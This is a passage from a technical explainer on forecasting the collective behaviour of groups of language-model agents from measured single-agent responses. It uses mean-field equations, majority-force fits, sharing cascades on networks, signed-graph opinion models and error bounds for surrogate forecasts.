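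For the same reason, $\Gamma$ is not a test of weak or strong emergence, although Fan and colleagues treat $\Gamma=1$ as the boundary of what they call "synergetic emergence". Two agents that block each other in a doorway have a $\Gamma$ below 1, and anyone who knows their routes can predict this.

Contact can change how agents fail without much changing their average success rate, so comparing averages alone can miss its effect. Kim and colleagues report overall success rates of 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for agents with a coordinator. But the coordinated agents lost track of earlier information less often (8.3% against at least 15.8%), and they sometimes misunderstood one another or got in one another's way, which a single agent can't do.

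Averages are even less informative about rare failures. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of deleting an important file. If the agents act independently, a run has one deletion on average, and ten or more occur in fewer than one run in ten million. Now suppose the agents copy one another so closely that all 100 delete a file in 1% of runs and none do in the rest. The average is still one deletion per run, so a tester who compares only the averages would find no difference between the two groups. The tester would need hundreds of runs of the connected group to be confident of seeing a mass deletion.

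## Predicting a fully mixed group from one agent's responses

When every agent in a group can see or meet every other, a tester can measure how one agent responds to different situations and use those measurements to calculate what the whole group will do. The calculation uses *mean-field theory*, which treats each agent as responding to an average over the others, so the tester doesn't have to track who influenced whom.

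1. List the social situations an agent can face, such as a group in which 50%, 60% or 70% of the others support an option.
2. Put one agent in each situation many times and record how often it takes each action.
3. Fit a curve to these frequencies. This is the agent's response function.
4. Put the curve into an equation for how the group average changes, and solve it.
5. Run some full groups of real agents and compare them with the forecast.

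### How one agent responds to a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied a choice between two meaningless opinions, k and z. Half the agents started with each. The harness picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The answer became that agent's opinion, and the harness picked again. In a group of $N$ agents, $N$ of these updates make one round. The agents had no memory, so a response function that depends only on the current list is enough to describe them.

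Physicists who study opinions often write the two options as +1 and −1, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, explain. The average opinion is then

$$m=\frac{N_+-N_-}{N},$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents on each side. If 60 agents out of 100 hold the first opinion, $m=0.2$. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent adopts the first opinion with a probability close to

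$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and $\beta$, called the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. An agent with $\beta=0$ picks either option with equal probability whatever the list contains, and an agent with a very large $\beta$ almost always joins the majority.

They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all of which their developers have since replaced. The formula fitted all but GPT-3.5 Turbo well, which tended to go against small majorities. According to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo later said that every model tested obeyed the same law, but the 2025 preprint reports GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception.

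Measuring $\beta$ precisely can take thousands of queries. Suppose an agent sees a 60–40 list 200 times and chooses the majority opinion 130 times. The formula gives $\beta\approx1.5$, but the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7. With 5,000 queries, the margin falls to about ±0.15. This precision matters because groups behave very differently when $\beta$ is above 1 than when it is below 1.

### From the agent to the group

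Consider one update. The agent that the harness picks has, on average, the opinion $m$. Its new opinion is +1 with probability $P(m)$ and −1 otherwise, which averages $2P(m)-1=\tanh(\beta m)$. With time measured in rounds, the group average therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\tanh(\beta m)-m.$$

The average stops changing when $m=\tanh(\beta m)$. Comparing the two sides of this equation shows where a group ends up:

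| Present average $m$ | $\tanh(0.8m)$ | $\tanh(1.5m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With $\beta=0.8$, the result is always smaller than $m$, so any majority shrinks until the group is evenly split at $m=0$, the only solution. With $\beta=1.5$, a small majority grows and a unanimous group loses some of its members, and both settle at $m\approx0.86$, where 93% of agents are on one side. By symmetry, −0.86 is also a solution. An even split is a solution too, but any majority, however small, moves the group away from it.

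The threshold is at $\beta=1$ because $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$ when $m$ is small, so each agent in effect multiplies a small majority by $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, an agent that sees a 55–45 list picks the majority opinion about 55% of the time, so the majority neither grows nor shrinks on average. A majority grows only if agents choose it more often than its share of the list.

De Marzo and colleagues swapped the names of the opinions at random, so that a preference for the letter k could not favour either side. Without that precaution, we can describe a built-in preference by adding a constant $h$, which physicists call an external field:

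$$m=\tanh(\beta m+h).$$

When $\beta=1.5$ and $h$ is greater than about 0.21, the solution on the disfavoured side disappears, and a large group ends up on the favoured side wherever it starts. An agent with $h=0.21$ that sees an evenly split list picks the favoured option about 60% of the time, so a preference of this size in individual agents can determine the outcome for the whole group.

### The critical group size

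A lasting majority is not the same as unanimity. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent picks the minority opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so we should expect about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. This number is below one when

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N.$$

De Marzo and colleagues arrive at the same threshold by comparing the gap between the usual majority and unanimity with the size of the group's random fluctuations. The time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of $N$ above the threshold but exponentially below it, so in practice a large group below the threshold never becomes unanimous. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

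The majority force also changes with group size. For most models it weakens as the list gets longer, while the threshold rises. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not reached |

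Full simulations agree with these values. In 20 runs with 50 agents each, GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity every time. Llama 3 70B, whose critical size is below 50, moved towards unanimity but did not reach it within ten rounds. In another simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents started as one group, and any group that failed to agree split in two. This continued until the groups were small enough to be stable, and one stable group had 25 members. There is less evidence for large groups, because the average times for GPT-4 Turbo come from three runs with 500 agents and one run with 1,000.

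This successfully reduces the group's behaviour to one agent's response function, but that function has to be measured at each group size. A tester who measured Llama 3's majority force with a list of ten agents and assumed it was the same at every group size would predict unanimity in groups that never reach it.

### Why the majority force weakens

One possible explanation is that models cannot tell which opinion is ahead on a long list. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence, where each letter's share was between 40% and 60%. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (76%) and GPT-4 Turbo (75%). Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo followed majorities far less than the other two did. The researchers concluded that the weakening depends on the social wording of the prompt and is not just a failure to count.

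Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models and reached a different conclusion. The agents followed a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, at every list length, but their response to weak majorities faded as the list grew. When Itkin added the exact count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling as the group grew. This suggests that the critical size results from an agent's limited ability to perceive a weak majority. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both much newer than the models De Marzo and colleagues used, responded as if they had counted perfectly, and their majority force did not decline.

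The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two explanations. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not fall as the list got longer, so it can identify a weak majority. When asked which opinion it wants to support, it seems to use that information less reliably, unless the prompt supplies the count. The limit is therefore in how GPT-4o uses the list to make a choice, and the wording of the question affects it.

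Itkin also defines the critical size differently, so some of the numbers are hard to compare. He uses the size at which $\beta$ falls to 1 and attributes that definition to De Marzo and colleagues, who actually use the size at which $\beta$ falls to $\tfrac12\ln N$. DeepSeek's chat model has a steady majority force of about 1.9, so its critical size is infinite by Itkin's definition and about 45 by the original. Both can be true because they concern different group-level variables, the persistence of a majority and unanimity. A group of 1,000 such agents would keep a majority of about 97% indefinitely but would almost never be unanimous. The looser definition probably also explains part of the gap between Itkin's figure for GPT-4o, about 900, and the original figure of 80.

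### Replacing agents with a fitted formula

Itkin mainly proposes using the same method for richer decisions. A tester collects a few hundred to a few thousand answers from a language model, fits a surrogate (a simple statistical model) to them, and runs thousands of surrogates on a laptop. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy where each household is a language-model agent that decides each month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin's surrogate has 12 parameters, and collecting 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.44.

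Before fitting anything, Itkin checks whether the group-level result depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, a negative relation between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. Households that tossed a coin to decide whether to work produced an even stronger correlation of −0.998. Output in this simulated economy depends almost entirely on how many people work, so the relation would appear however the agents decided whether to work.

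The Phillips curve, a negative relation between unemployment and inflation, does depend on behaviour. The published correlation with GPT agents was −0.619. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek gave −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. The surrogates reproduce the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the model and the prompt. Itkin did not run the original models, so the comparison does not test whether a surrogate economy matches an economy of the agents it was fitted to.

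If every agent receives the same group-wide signal, the random part of a surrogate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many agents halve it. Errors in how agents perceive the signal may not shrink as the group grows. Suppose agents with $\beta=3$ face an average of $m=0.5$. If they all read it correctly, 95% choose the majority. If half read it as 0.2 and half as 0.8, the average reading is still 0.5, but only 88% choose the majority, because the response curve is steeper between 0.2 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.8. Itkin found this effect in the surrogate's decisions about work, where the error stayed at 0.018 as the population grew from 100 to 3,200.

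### Agents that meet in pairs and remember

In the letter game, an agent sees only its own last few rounds, so the average opinion is not enough to predict what it will do. Flint and colleagues therefore track the share $x_k$ of agents with each possible memory $k$. For very large groups, the shares change according to

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j\;-\;x_k.$$

The term $-x_k$ removes agents with memory $k$ when they play another round and update their memory. The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent then has memory $k$. Summing $x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$ over all pairs of memories gives the total flow into $k$, including agents whose memory was already $k$ and stays the same.

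$P_k(i,j)$ comes directly from single-agent measurements. Let $q_i$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ names the first of the two words. A meeting has four possible outcomes:

| First agent names | Its partner names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | Word 1 | $q_i q_j$ |
| Word 1 | Word 2 | $q_i(1-q_j)$ |
| Word 2 | Word 1 | $(1-q_i)q_j$ |
| Word 2 | Word 2 | $(1-q_i)(1-q_j)$ |

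(The preprint repeats the third probability in place of the fourth, evidently by mistake, since the four must add up to 1.) The harness adds the outcome to the agent's memory and drops the oldest round if the memory is full. $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability of the outcome that leads to memory $k$, or zero if no outcome does.

Suppose agents remember only one round and currently name word 1 in 60% of cases. Both partners then name it in 36% of meetings, so the share of agents that remember a match on word 1 moves towards 36%. That changes how often agents name word 1, and the calculation repeats. A five-round memory works the same way but needs 1,365 equations.

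A group in which everyone says the same word can stay that way if agents whose memories contain only that word always name it again. To test whether this agreement would survive a small disturbance, Flint and colleagues calculated the growth rate of the fastest-growing disturbance. A negative rate means that every small disturbance dies out. For Llama 3.1 and the words "White" and "African", the rate is +0.433 when everyone says "White" and −0.453 when everyone says "African", so only agreement on "African" is stable. For GPT-4o both rates are negative, and the winning word depends on where the group starts. For Llama 3.1 with "less" and "more", both rates are positive, so neither agreement is stable, and large simulated groups did often fail to agree.

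### How the outcome changes with group size

The equation describes an infinitely large group. To study finite groups, Flint and colleagues ran simulations using the stored response probabilities. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African". At four increasing group sizes, "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs.

Small groups are less predictable because chance matters more in them. Suppose a word wins whenever more than 47% of agents name it at the start, and each agent has an even chance of naming it. In a group of ten, the word loses 38% of the time, because four or fewer agents name it. In a group of 10,000, the share naming it is almost always within two percentage points of 50%, so the word almost always wins, even though the individual agents follow the same rule in both groups.

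The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". NERDS (2026), one author's research group in Copenhagen, wrote when announcing the study's publication in *PNAS* that the effects of size "cannot be extrapolated". This warning is fair for someone who has tested only a few small groups, but someone who has the table of one agent's responses can simulate any group size, which is how Flint and colleagues obtained these results.

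Whether larger groups agree more easily depends on what each agent sees. In the naming game, larger groups are more certain to settle on a particular word. An agent's prompt there describes only a few past meetings, however large the group is. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, larger groups are less able to reach unanimity. Every additional agent lengthens the list each agent sees and can weaken the majority force.

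### A test that found no gradual response

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a different mean-field formula and could not find a population to which it applied. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment. Groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The reward was greatest at position 12, where it paid $12g$, while a separate bonus $\gamma$ rewarded agents for choosing position 0, the target. Agents also earned a point for choosing the same position as their neighbours. The formula predicted that the group's average distance from the target would be proportional to

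$$\frac{Vg}{\gamma},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. Under this formula, a slightly larger bonus should bring the group slightly closer to the target. This is a *linear response*, and it requires the agents to remain spread out.

In all 72 runs, the variance stayed below 5.31, the minimum Qian had set for a valid test, and its median was zero. When the bonus was larger than the maximum reward, every agent in every run ended up at the target. When it was smaller, most groups gathered at or near position 12. With $\gamma=6$ and $12g=8.4$, seven groups went to the reward end and one settled almost exactly on the target. Qian describes the formula as "retired, not falsified" because the conditions it assumes never occurred.

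Two earlier tests with a much smaller model had also failed to produce a suitable population. In one, the agents stayed spread out but hardly responded to the rewards. Qian concludes that smooth mean-field models may not describe any real population of language models.

These results count against forecasts in which a small change in incentives always produces a small change in the group. They do not contradict the equation $m=\tanh(\beta m+h)$, which predicts both kinds of behaviour. If $\beta$ is below 1 and $h$ is small, the solution is approximately

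$$m\approx\frac{h}{1-\beta},$$

so doubling a small incentive doubles its effect. If $\beta=3$, nearly all the agents are on one side. An incentive to change sides has little effect until $h$ reaches about 1.3, and then the whole group switches. Without an incentive, early chance events decide which side a group joins. Collapse, sudden switching and different results from identical conditions are all what this theory predicts for agents that follow one another strongly. Qian did not fit such a curve to single agents, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theory either.

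Some groups stayed spread out in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, where the majority force of some older models fell below 1 as the group grew. Nobody offered those agents incentives, so we don't know whether they would have responded to them gradually. Qian's results come from one current model family in one small game, and another developer's models might behave differently.

### How the method fails

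**The tester uses the wrong prompt.** A response function describes an agent in a particular harness, and small changes of wording can alter it. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt, and for Llama 3 70B, two of them produced very different curves that the $\tanh$ formula did not fit. The names of the options matter too. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that randomly swapping the names no longer removed the bias. A tester should therefore copy the prompts from the real swarm, including their length and any count of what other agents are doing.

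**The group contains different models.** Flint and colleagues, like De Marzo and colleagues, used copies of one model in each group. In a mixed group, the tester has to measure each type of agent and average their responses, weighted by the number of agents of each type. Averaging their majority forces instead can give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose half the agents have $\beta=3$ and the other half toss a coin ($\beta=0$), so that the average $\beta$ is 1.5. A group in which every agent had $\beta=1.5$ would settle with 93% on one side. The mixed group's average response is $\tfrac12\tanh(3m)$, so it settles at $m\approx0.43$, or about 71% on one side.

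**The response function leaves out memory.** In Flint and colleagues' tests, groups of Phi-4 agents came closest to the older naming-game model with its fixed bias, but even they differed strongly from its forecast for five of the eleven word pairs. Itkin found that earlier encounters influenced DeepSeek's attitudes 47% as much as the current encounter did, and that this influence faded after a few encounters. A tester can check for memory effects by showing an agent the same current situation after several different histories. If its answers differ, the forecast has to include the history.

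**The group is small.** Mean-field equations predict an average path and leave out chance. If a group starts evenly split, the equation for $m$ predicts that it will stay that way, even with $\beta=3$. A real group of ten would quickly move to one side or the other, with equal probability. Simulating a group of the actual size, with each agent's action drawn from the measured response function, accounts for this.

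## Predicting agents on a network, and checking the forecast for the group

On a network, an agent sees only its own contacts, such as the accounts it follows, and some agents have many more contacts than others. Mean-field theory can still work, but the tester first has to find out whether an agent responds to the number or the fraction of its contacts who have done something.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this for the sharing of social media posts. They placed 1,000 copies of a small open model, Mistral 7B, on a network and chose some at random as seeds, which had already shared a post at the start. They told every agent with at least one sharing contact that $m$ of the $k$ peers it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. Agents that declined were asked again whenever more of their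 contacts shared, and no agent could undo a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers. They used four posts: migration must be limited, migration must be stopped, the police should be defunded, and everybody should have the right to own a gun.

### Why 2 of 10 and 20 of 100 give different answers

The response function here is

$$f(m,k)=P(\text{the agent shares when asked}\mid m\text{ of its }k\text{ contacts have shared}).$$

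Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 queries for each pair of $m$ and $k$, with up to 155 contacts. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01, whichever post it saw. When 20 of 100 had shared, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a rule based on the fraction alone cannot be right. A rule based on the number alone also fails:

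| Contacts | Fraction at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share | The same point as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

(The ranges cover the four posts.) The number of sharers needed rises with the number of contacts, but more slowly.

Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that agents follow majorities less strongly in larger groups. But group size has a different effect in each result. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a weaker majority force flattens the response curve, which still crosses 50% where the group is evenly split, whereas here the crossing point moves.

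The content of a post affects sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it was the gun post and 0.23 or less if it was any of the other three. Agents with many contacts treated the four posts much more alike.

### From single decisions to a cascade

An agent with $m$ sharing contacts has had $m$ chances to share, one each time the number went up. The probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

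$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr).$$

If an agent says yes to sharing 20% of the time when one contact has shared and 40% of the time when two have, the probability that it has shared after both chances is $1-0.8\times0.6=0.52$. These repeated chances make agents with many contacts even more likely to share. An agent with twenty chances at 5% each has a 64% probability of sharing.

To forecast the whole cascade, let $\rho_0$ be the fraction of seeds and $q$ the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared. Then

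$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k),$$

where $w_k$ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with $k$ contacts. The inner sum averages $F$ over how many of the agent's other $k-1$ contacts have shared. It leaves out the contact at the near end of the link, because the question is whether the agent shared without that contact's influence. Starting from $q=0$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives the value at which the cascade stops, and a similar sum over all $k$ contacts gives the final share of agents that have shared, $\rho_\infty$. The method assumes that the network has few short loops, so that an agent's contacts influence it separately.

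The same equation shows when a post can spread from a tiny seed. If everyone has three contacts, a new sharer can influence two of them, because it got the post from the third. For the gun post, each new sharer therefore produces $2\times0.82=1.64$ further sharers on average, and the cascade grows. For the post about stopping migration, the average is $2\times0.02=0.04$, and the cascade soon dies out.

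Baumann and Starnini tested three kinds of network. Two had random links, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, a Barabási–Albert network, most agents had three to five contacts and a few had more than a hundred. The forecast based on $f(m,k)$ came close to the real cascades on all three, including the fraction of seeds at which a cascade suddenly reached most of the network. The police post, and to a lesser extent the post about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than forecast. Errors in the measured probabilities may explain this, because each can be off by several percentage points and small errors have large effects near a tipping point.

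This agreement is expected because the agents had no memory and their prompts contained only the post and the two numbers, so $f(m,k)$ describes each decision completely. An agent that remembered refusing a post might be more likely to refuse it again, and the product formula for $F$ would then be wrong. The forecast's large error without the number of contacts is more informative than this agreement.

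### What averaging over agents does

Suppose the tester averages the measured curves into one, $\bar f(m/k)$, that depends only on the fraction of an agent's contacts who have shared the post. On the Barabási–Albert network, this curve predicts that every post will spread widely from a seed of 1% or less, whereas the full response gives tipping points between 4% and 13%. The average gives equal weight to each number of contacts that occurs in the network. Agents with ten or more contacts are therefore 94% of the average but only 11% of the population. They need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share before they do, so the averaged curve makes agents with few contacts share too readily.

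Averaging can also make a forecast too low. On the network with two contacts per agent, the real gun post spread from a seed of about 1.6% to about 73% of agents. The averaged response missed this because it set the probability of sharing at 0.45 instead of 0.82 for an agent with one of three contacts sharing. Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduces the mean error over all posts and networks from 14 to 9 percentage points, but it makes some individual forecasts worse.

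A response measured in one large group gives an even worse forecast. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response they had measured with 155 contacts, where an agent needs 8–12% of its contacts to share a post before it does too. When they applied the response by the fraction of contacts sharing, every post spread from the smallest seed, because one sharer among three contacts is far above that threshold. Almost nothing spread when they used the number of sharers instead, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen sharers.

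They also derived a formula for the error. Let $\delta F(m,k)$ be the difference between the full and averaged versions of $F$. When the difference is small, each $\delta F(m,k)$ changes the final share of agents that have shared by $\delta F(m,k)$ times a weight $W(m,k)$, and the total error is the sum of these changes. The weight has two terms:

$$W(m,k)=(1-\rho_0)\,p_k\,b_m(k)\;+\;(1-\rho_0)\,\chi R'\,w_k\,b_m(k-1).$$

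Here $p_k$ is the fraction of agents with $k$ contacts, and $b_m(n)$ is the probability, in the averaged forecast, that $m$ of $n$ contacts have shared. The first term is the direct effect on agents in that situation. The second is the effect of those agents on others, where $R'$ converts a change in $q$ into a change in the final share. The amplification factor is

$$\chi=1+G'+G'^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-G'},$$

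where $G'$ is the average number of further sharers that one extra sharer produces. If $G'$ is 0.5, the network doubles a small error, and if $G'$ is 0.9, it multiplies the error by ten. At the tipping point $G'$ reaches 1 and the formula breaks down.

The formula estimated the error to within 20% in most cases where the two forecasts stayed close. It overestimated the largest of these errors by about a third, and it does not apply when only one forecast has a global cascade, as on the Barabási–Albert network. No standard correction can fix an averaged response, because the formula's weights $W$ depend on which situations arise during the cascade. Responses to two posts can depend on the number of contacts equally strongly overall but in different situations. On the same network, errors for such posts differed by a factor of about two.

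Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. A tester can then use the response to make forecasts for any network with the same range of contacts. Baumann and Starnini used only one model, much weaker than current ones, and one wording of the prompt.

### Friendly and unfriendly contacts

Agents in most swarms also read what their contacts write. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents that exchanged short messages for eight rounds. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement. All agents in a group used the same model, but each had its own persona. For mathematics, the persona was an expert who had seen the solution to a different problem.

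The networks were *signed graphs*, in which each link is either friendly or unfriendly. The harness sorted each agent's incoming messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with the source. The agent saw only the latest round's messages. It then voted five times, and the majority vote became its opinion, $s_i=+1$ or $-1$.

El and colleagues described each agent's next opinion with a formula from the physics of magnets. In simplified notation,

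$$P(s_i=+1)=\sigma\Bigl(a\sum_{\text{friendly }j}s_j+b\sum_{\text{unfriendly }j}s_j+g_i\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which the formula calculates from its persona and the question. For GPT-4o mini on political statements, $a=3.00$ and $b=-0.47$. An agent with no leaning and one friendly contact that says yes will say yes 95% of the time. If an unfriendly contact also says yes, this falls to 93%.

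Unfriendly contacts had surprisingly little effect. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, $b$ was positive, so agents moved slightly towards contacts they supposedly tended to disagree with. El and colleagues use this to explain why most groups approached consensus instead of splitting into stable camps.

They fitted the numbers to half the questions and tested the formula on the other half. Because agents seldom change their minds, a forecast that everyone will stay put looks accurate. El and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy over four cases, according to whether an agent changed or kept its opinion and which opinion it ended up with. Guessing scores 50%. On new questions and new random graphs, the results were:

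| Model and questions | Next round | All rounds from the start | Best simple baseline from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, political | 86.3% | 77.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, political | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, political | 78.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 80.8% | 69.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, mathematics | 80.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
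| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 85.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 76.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

One baseline assumes that no agent changes its opinion, another ignores all contacts, and a third has each agent respond to the average of the whole group. The formula predicts the next round well. When it forecasts from the opening opinions alone, it loses much of its advantage over the baselines, and almost all of it for Gemma and Llama on mathematics.

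The formula also worked on kinds of graph it had not been fitted to. For GPT-4o mini on square and triangular grids and on a family of more regular signed graphs, it predicted the next round with 85% to 98% accuracy and whole runs with 60% to 89%. El and colleagues then fitted it to groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy was again about 80% for the next round and 67% to 70% for whole runs, so the result is not limited to older models.

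These figures are for individual agents. For groups, El and colleagues sorted runs into five types, such as those that kept their first majority and those that reversed it. The formula predicted the share of each type to within about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics, although it greatly overestimated how many agents would keep changing their minds. It did not predict which type a particular group would be, and no forecast from the opening opinions could do so reliably, because repeated runs of the same group often ended differently.

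The fitted numbers also provide evidence about the effect of arguments. In all four models, friendly contacts with the correct answer to a mathematics problem had more influence than those with the wrong one. Groups also switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Choi and colleagues' model of debate cannot produce these results because its agents only count answers, and El and colleagues' main formula cannot because it discards the text of the messages.

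### When better individual predictions improve the group forecast

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these runs, excluding 145 with inconsistent records. Itkin fitted several surrogate models that differed only in their inputs. One used the group's average opinion, another added the opinions of an agent's own contacts, and a third added the previous two rounds. Each was scored on how well it predicted single decisions and how well it forecast the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, given only the opening opinions.

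The score for single decisions was log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate assigned to what the agent did. On new questions, adding the contacts' opinions cut the average log loss by about 42%, from 0.36 to 0.21, but cut the error in the group average by only about 10%, from 0.33 to 0.29. An error of 0.29 means that the forecast share of agents holding an opinion is wrong by about 15 percentage points.

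The individual gain appeared in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. The group gain was less reliable. When both the questions and the graphs were new, Itkin could not distinguish it from zero in the main analysis, though he could after adding information about personas and questions. Adding the previous two rounds improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not measurably change the group forecast.

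In one case, predictions of individuals improved while the forecast for the group got worse. For Llama agents discussing new political statements on new graphs, adding contacts' opinions reduced log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A surrogate that ignored all other agents was worst at predicting individuals, with a log loss of 0.224, but its group error was only 0.17. Itkin chose this case because it was striking, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

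Suppose, for example, that half the agents will certainly say yes and half will certainly say no. Surrogate A gives every agent a 50% chance of yes. It does not distinguish between agents, and its log loss is 0.69, but its forecast that 50% of the group will say yes is exactly right. Surrogate B gives the first half a 99% chance and the second half a 20% chance. Its log loss is only 0.12, yet it forecasts that 59.5% of the group will say yes. B's group forecast is worse because its errors, though smaller than A's, are mostly in the same direction and so don't cancel out as A's do.

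Itkin also ran new groups, in which local versions of Gemma and Qwen discussed 20 new statements, and forecast the discussions with surrogates fitted to old questions. Adding past rounds improved individual predictions for both models, but made the group forecast worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. He then fixed the surrogates and the rules of comparison before collecting runs on 24 more statements. These runs did not confirm either group effect in forecasts from the opening opinions. In separate tests with two larger models, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.2, including contacts in surrogates fitted to each question did not clearly improve the group forecast.

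### How a surrogate's errors accumulate

In a test on single decisions, every input to the surrogate is real. In a forecast from the start, the surrogate's first-round outputs become its inputs for the second round, so it may soon receive inputs from situations that the real group never reached.

How much errors then build up depends on the group. Suppose a surrogate adds a new error of one percentage point to the share of yes answers in each round. If the agents' responses halve any error already present, the total after eight rounds is $1+0.5+0.5^2+\cdots+0.5^7$, or about two points. If they multiply it by 1.5, as a group does when it amplifies small majorities, the total is about 49 points. A test on single decisions would give the same result in both cases. This build-up of error is the same kind of amplification as $\chi$ in a cascade.

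Forecast errors can also come from past rounds. When Itkin investigated the poor Gemma forecasts, he found that the surrogate had drifted towards agreement and that the invented past opinions it used as history made the drift worse.

Short training runs create a different problem. Itkin's first surrogates learned from three rounds. Their inputs included the opening opinion and the opinion from two rounds earlier, and when there was no opinion from two rounds earlier, he used the opening one instead. The two inputs were therefore identical throughout training, so he could not tell from the data which one mattered. They can differ from the fourth prediction onwards, so two surrogates that fit the training data equally well can then produce different forecasts.

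### What the divergence bound guarantees

There is a mathematical limit on how wrong a group forecast can be, given how well the surrogate matches single decisions. Let $P$ be the true distribution over complete runs and $Q$ the surrogate's. The *divergence* $D$ is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over real runs, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For any group-level variable with a limited range,

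$$|\text{error in its expected value}|\le\text{range}\times\sqrt{D/2}.$$

If the agents decide independently once the recorded history is given, $D$ is the sum of the divergences for all their decisions. Take 32 agents, eight rounds and a divergence of 0.01 per decision. That is quite a good match: it is what results if an agent says yes 50% of the time and the surrogate says 43%. But

$$D=32\times8\times0.01=2.56,\qquad\sqrt{2.56/2}\approx1.13.$$

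The bound is 113% of the range, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 100%. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the range, the divergence per decision would have to be below 0.00008, which is about as accurate as predicting 49.4% when the true probability is 50%. Larger groups and longer runs require even more accurate predictions.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the small errors reinforce each other, and the actual error may be much smaller. But improving the surrogate's individual predictions lowers only the bound, and the actual error can still rise. In practice $D$ is also hard to know. Log loss includes the agents' own randomness as well as the surrogate's mistakes, and the total has an extra term if agents' decisions are correlated in ways the recorded history doesn't explain. For example, two agents' decisions could be correlated in this way if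 both agents read the same persuasive message but the record contains only opinions.

### Checks for a group forecast

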